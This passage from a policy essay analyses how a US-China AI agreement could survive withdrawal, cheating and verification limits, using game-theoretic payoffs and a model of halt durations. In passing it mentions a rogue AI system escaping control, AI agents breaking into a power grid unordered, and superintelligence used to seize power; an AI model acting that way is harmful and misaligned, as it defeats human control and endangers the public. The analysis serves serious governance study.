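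Scher and colleagues would require a year's notice of withdrawal, three times as long as Finke recommends. During that year, the departing state would also have to disable its large chip clusters or send them to a location abroad approved by the Executive Council. They acknowledge that this goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. A government that thinks its survival is at stake is unlikely to give up its chips as it withdraws, so its partner could hope for a year's warning but should not count on the clusters being disabled or sent abroad. The American suspension of the INF Treaty also shows that a notice period can lose much of its value if a party may suspend its obligations immediately.

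Phasing in obligations would reduce what either side could lose if the other suddenly withdrew. The two governments might begin by telling each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased models have become, as *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes. Each could then place a small share of its chips under monitoring, and a larger share once the other had done the same. But good conduct in the easy stages may show only that cheating wasn't yet worthwhile.

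Finke would limit the agreement to five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the cap. If the parties rejected those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A president who dislikes a five-year agreement may simply wait for it to expire, which is an advantage for Beijing. But Finke recognises that companies could also spend the last year preparing to race. He ranks clear verification of the conditions below national sovereignty, which seems the wrong order for these two states. If the conditions were vague, either state could announce that they had been met and start training.

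Changing the agreement's legal form would mainly address China's fear that the United States would withdraw. Senate approval and a law barring withdrawal without Congress's consent would help a little, though a president might ignore the law. Congress could do more by writing the cap into an ordinary statute that applied whether or not the agreement survived. If a president then left the agreement, American companies still could not lawfully exceed the cap until Congress repealed the statute, although the president could decline to enforce it. China could pass a similar law, but its legislature would repeal it whenever the party leadership wished.

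### When reputation is too small a penalty

Finke assumes the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, but Patell and Guest give reasons to doubt that this would be enough. They consider a different American promise, one not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, but the difficulty is similar.

Breaking a public promise damages a government's reputation, so making one can reassure a rival. The damage has to outweigh what even an aggressive government would expect to gain by breaking the promise. Otherwise, such a government could pretend to be restrained until it was strong enough to break its word. If AI offered overwhelming power, almost no loss of reputation would be enough to deter a government from breaking its promise. The people in charge might also change, or want different things once they had that power.

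Patell and Guest find reassurance more feasible when a rival is unsure whether overwhelming power is possible or whether the United States would abuse it. A modest signal might then be enough to prevent a war. They also discuss ways of making the feared action difficult or impossible, which would not depend on reputation. Finke mentions one such arrangement for an AI agreement, in which members jointly hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any member can stop development by withholding its key. If engineers could make this secure, it would protect China and the United States against each other's exit.

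### Putting numbers in the promise

A compute cap stated in FLOP would leave less room for argument than Xi's words on the Spratlys did, as long as neither side could change the counting method alone. China did this with its carbon intensity figures.

The number would still go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same limit on ability for three years, negotiators would have to lower the cap to:

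10²⁴ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²² FLOP

A ban on research might slow this, if inspectors could enforce it. Developers can also get better answers from an existing model by letting it compute for longer, which a cap on training doesn't cover.

Agreed tests of what models can do would address the danger more directly than a numerical cap. Scher and Thiergart describe secure hardware on which one country could test another's model without either seeing the other's secrets. But they think the science of testing models is still immature, and current chips may not withstand attack by a state. Tests could supplement a cap, but they are not ready to replace it.

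### Can self-interest replace trust?

The Center for American Progress argues that the two governments need only understand how dangerous it would be to lose control of advanced AI. It thinks the Chinese Communist Party has a selfish reason to cooperate, because a rogue system could threaten its rule, and the party may see a hurried American laboratory as the most likely source of such a system. American officials are not yet persuaded. On 8 September 2026, Bessent said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

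Katzke and Futerman make the same argument with game theory. Two states each choose whether to hold back from superintelligence or race to build it. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 10, and if both race, each gets 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps the last two figures, but their explanation requires this order.) The payoff for racing alone is so low because the winner might provoke a war, lose control of the superintelligence, or see a few people at home use it to seize power.

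Let *p* be the probability that the other state holds back:

Hold back: 10*p*

Race: 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Holding back is better if *p* is above 1/9. So each state would need only a little confidence in the other, and verification could be far from perfect.

Everything depends on the payoff of 2. A government that expected to control its system, and to win a lasting military advantage, would choose a much higher figure:

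| Payoff from racing alone | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.50 |
| 10 or more | No level is enough |

At 10 or more, even a state that completely trusts its partner gains nothing by holding back. Katzke and Futerman give an example of how easily a government might end up racing. In it, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. A government that cared only about its own survival would build the superintelligence.

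Inspections can still deter such a government if they are likely enough to catch cheating in time. Suppose racing alone is worth 20, but cheating is worth only 1 if the other side catches it in time, because both then race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection is above about 53%. If racing alone is worth 100, the chance has to be above about 91%. In the earlier invented example of State B, inspectors succeeded in 36% of cases, or 64% with better methods. The better methods would deter a state that values racing alone at 20, but not one that values it at 100.

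The self-interest argument is therefore weakest for a government that thinks it is about to win the AI race. Daley accepts this even for an agreement that only provides warning, since a leading country that expects a lasting advantage has no reason to warn others. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will produce such an advantage, because the winner would have to neutralise its rivals' ability to retaliate. A government that mistakenly expects one could still race.

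American confidence may also make talks more likely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump is more willing to allow them because he believes the United States is ahead, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### Three agreements that need different amounts of trust

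| Agreement | What each side gives up | What a cheat gains | What needs checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Some secrecy about accidents | Little | Whether officials answer, and whether their account is true |
| Duty to declare large training runs | Surprise | A hidden head start | Chip locations and logs |
| Development halt | The chance to lead | Possibly a decisive lead | Every large cluster, and research |

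An incident channel needs the least trust because it takes away no military option, and a state that stopped using it would mostly lose a convenience. Judging by the record, the most likely failure is that one side won't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The side that answers also has to believe the caller. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing would have to decide whether to believe Washington's assurance that nobody had ordered it.

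Under Daley's version of a duty to declare training runs, each state would announce any run above a set size in advance and let monitors follow it, but neither would have to stop training. Both governments have a history of incomplete declarations about biological work, so inspectors would have to compare declarations with chip records from the beginning. If one state cheated or left, the other would lose advance warning, but it would still have its own research programme and could speed it up.

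A halt is much riskier, because a state that complied would make no progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a halt in which the follower starts six months behind the leader. At first, the follower would need twelve months to catch up in secret, because it learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less left to learn as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the halt, so after two years the follower could catch up in 5.74 months.

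Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, then asks when the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than either state gains from the agreement. In his main example, this happens once the leader has less than 6.89 months to respond:

| Terms of the halt | How long both states can have reason to keep it |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
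| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It fails from the start |

Gan invented or borrowed most of the inputs, so the exact number of months means little. He also leaves out the secrets that inspections would reveal, and revealing them would make the agreement harder to sustain. Even so, all of these periods are much shorter than the five-year halt in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, one of the proposals he tests, or the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind. The two states could lengthen these periods by limiting new chips as well as training, but that would hurt industries that both governments want to expand.

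A follower that cheated would also catch up sooner if the two countries had more equal computing power. A follower still six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months at the start of the halt, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If China obtains more chips before an agreement begins, it may feel safer from an American exit, but the United States will have less time to respond to Chinese cheating.
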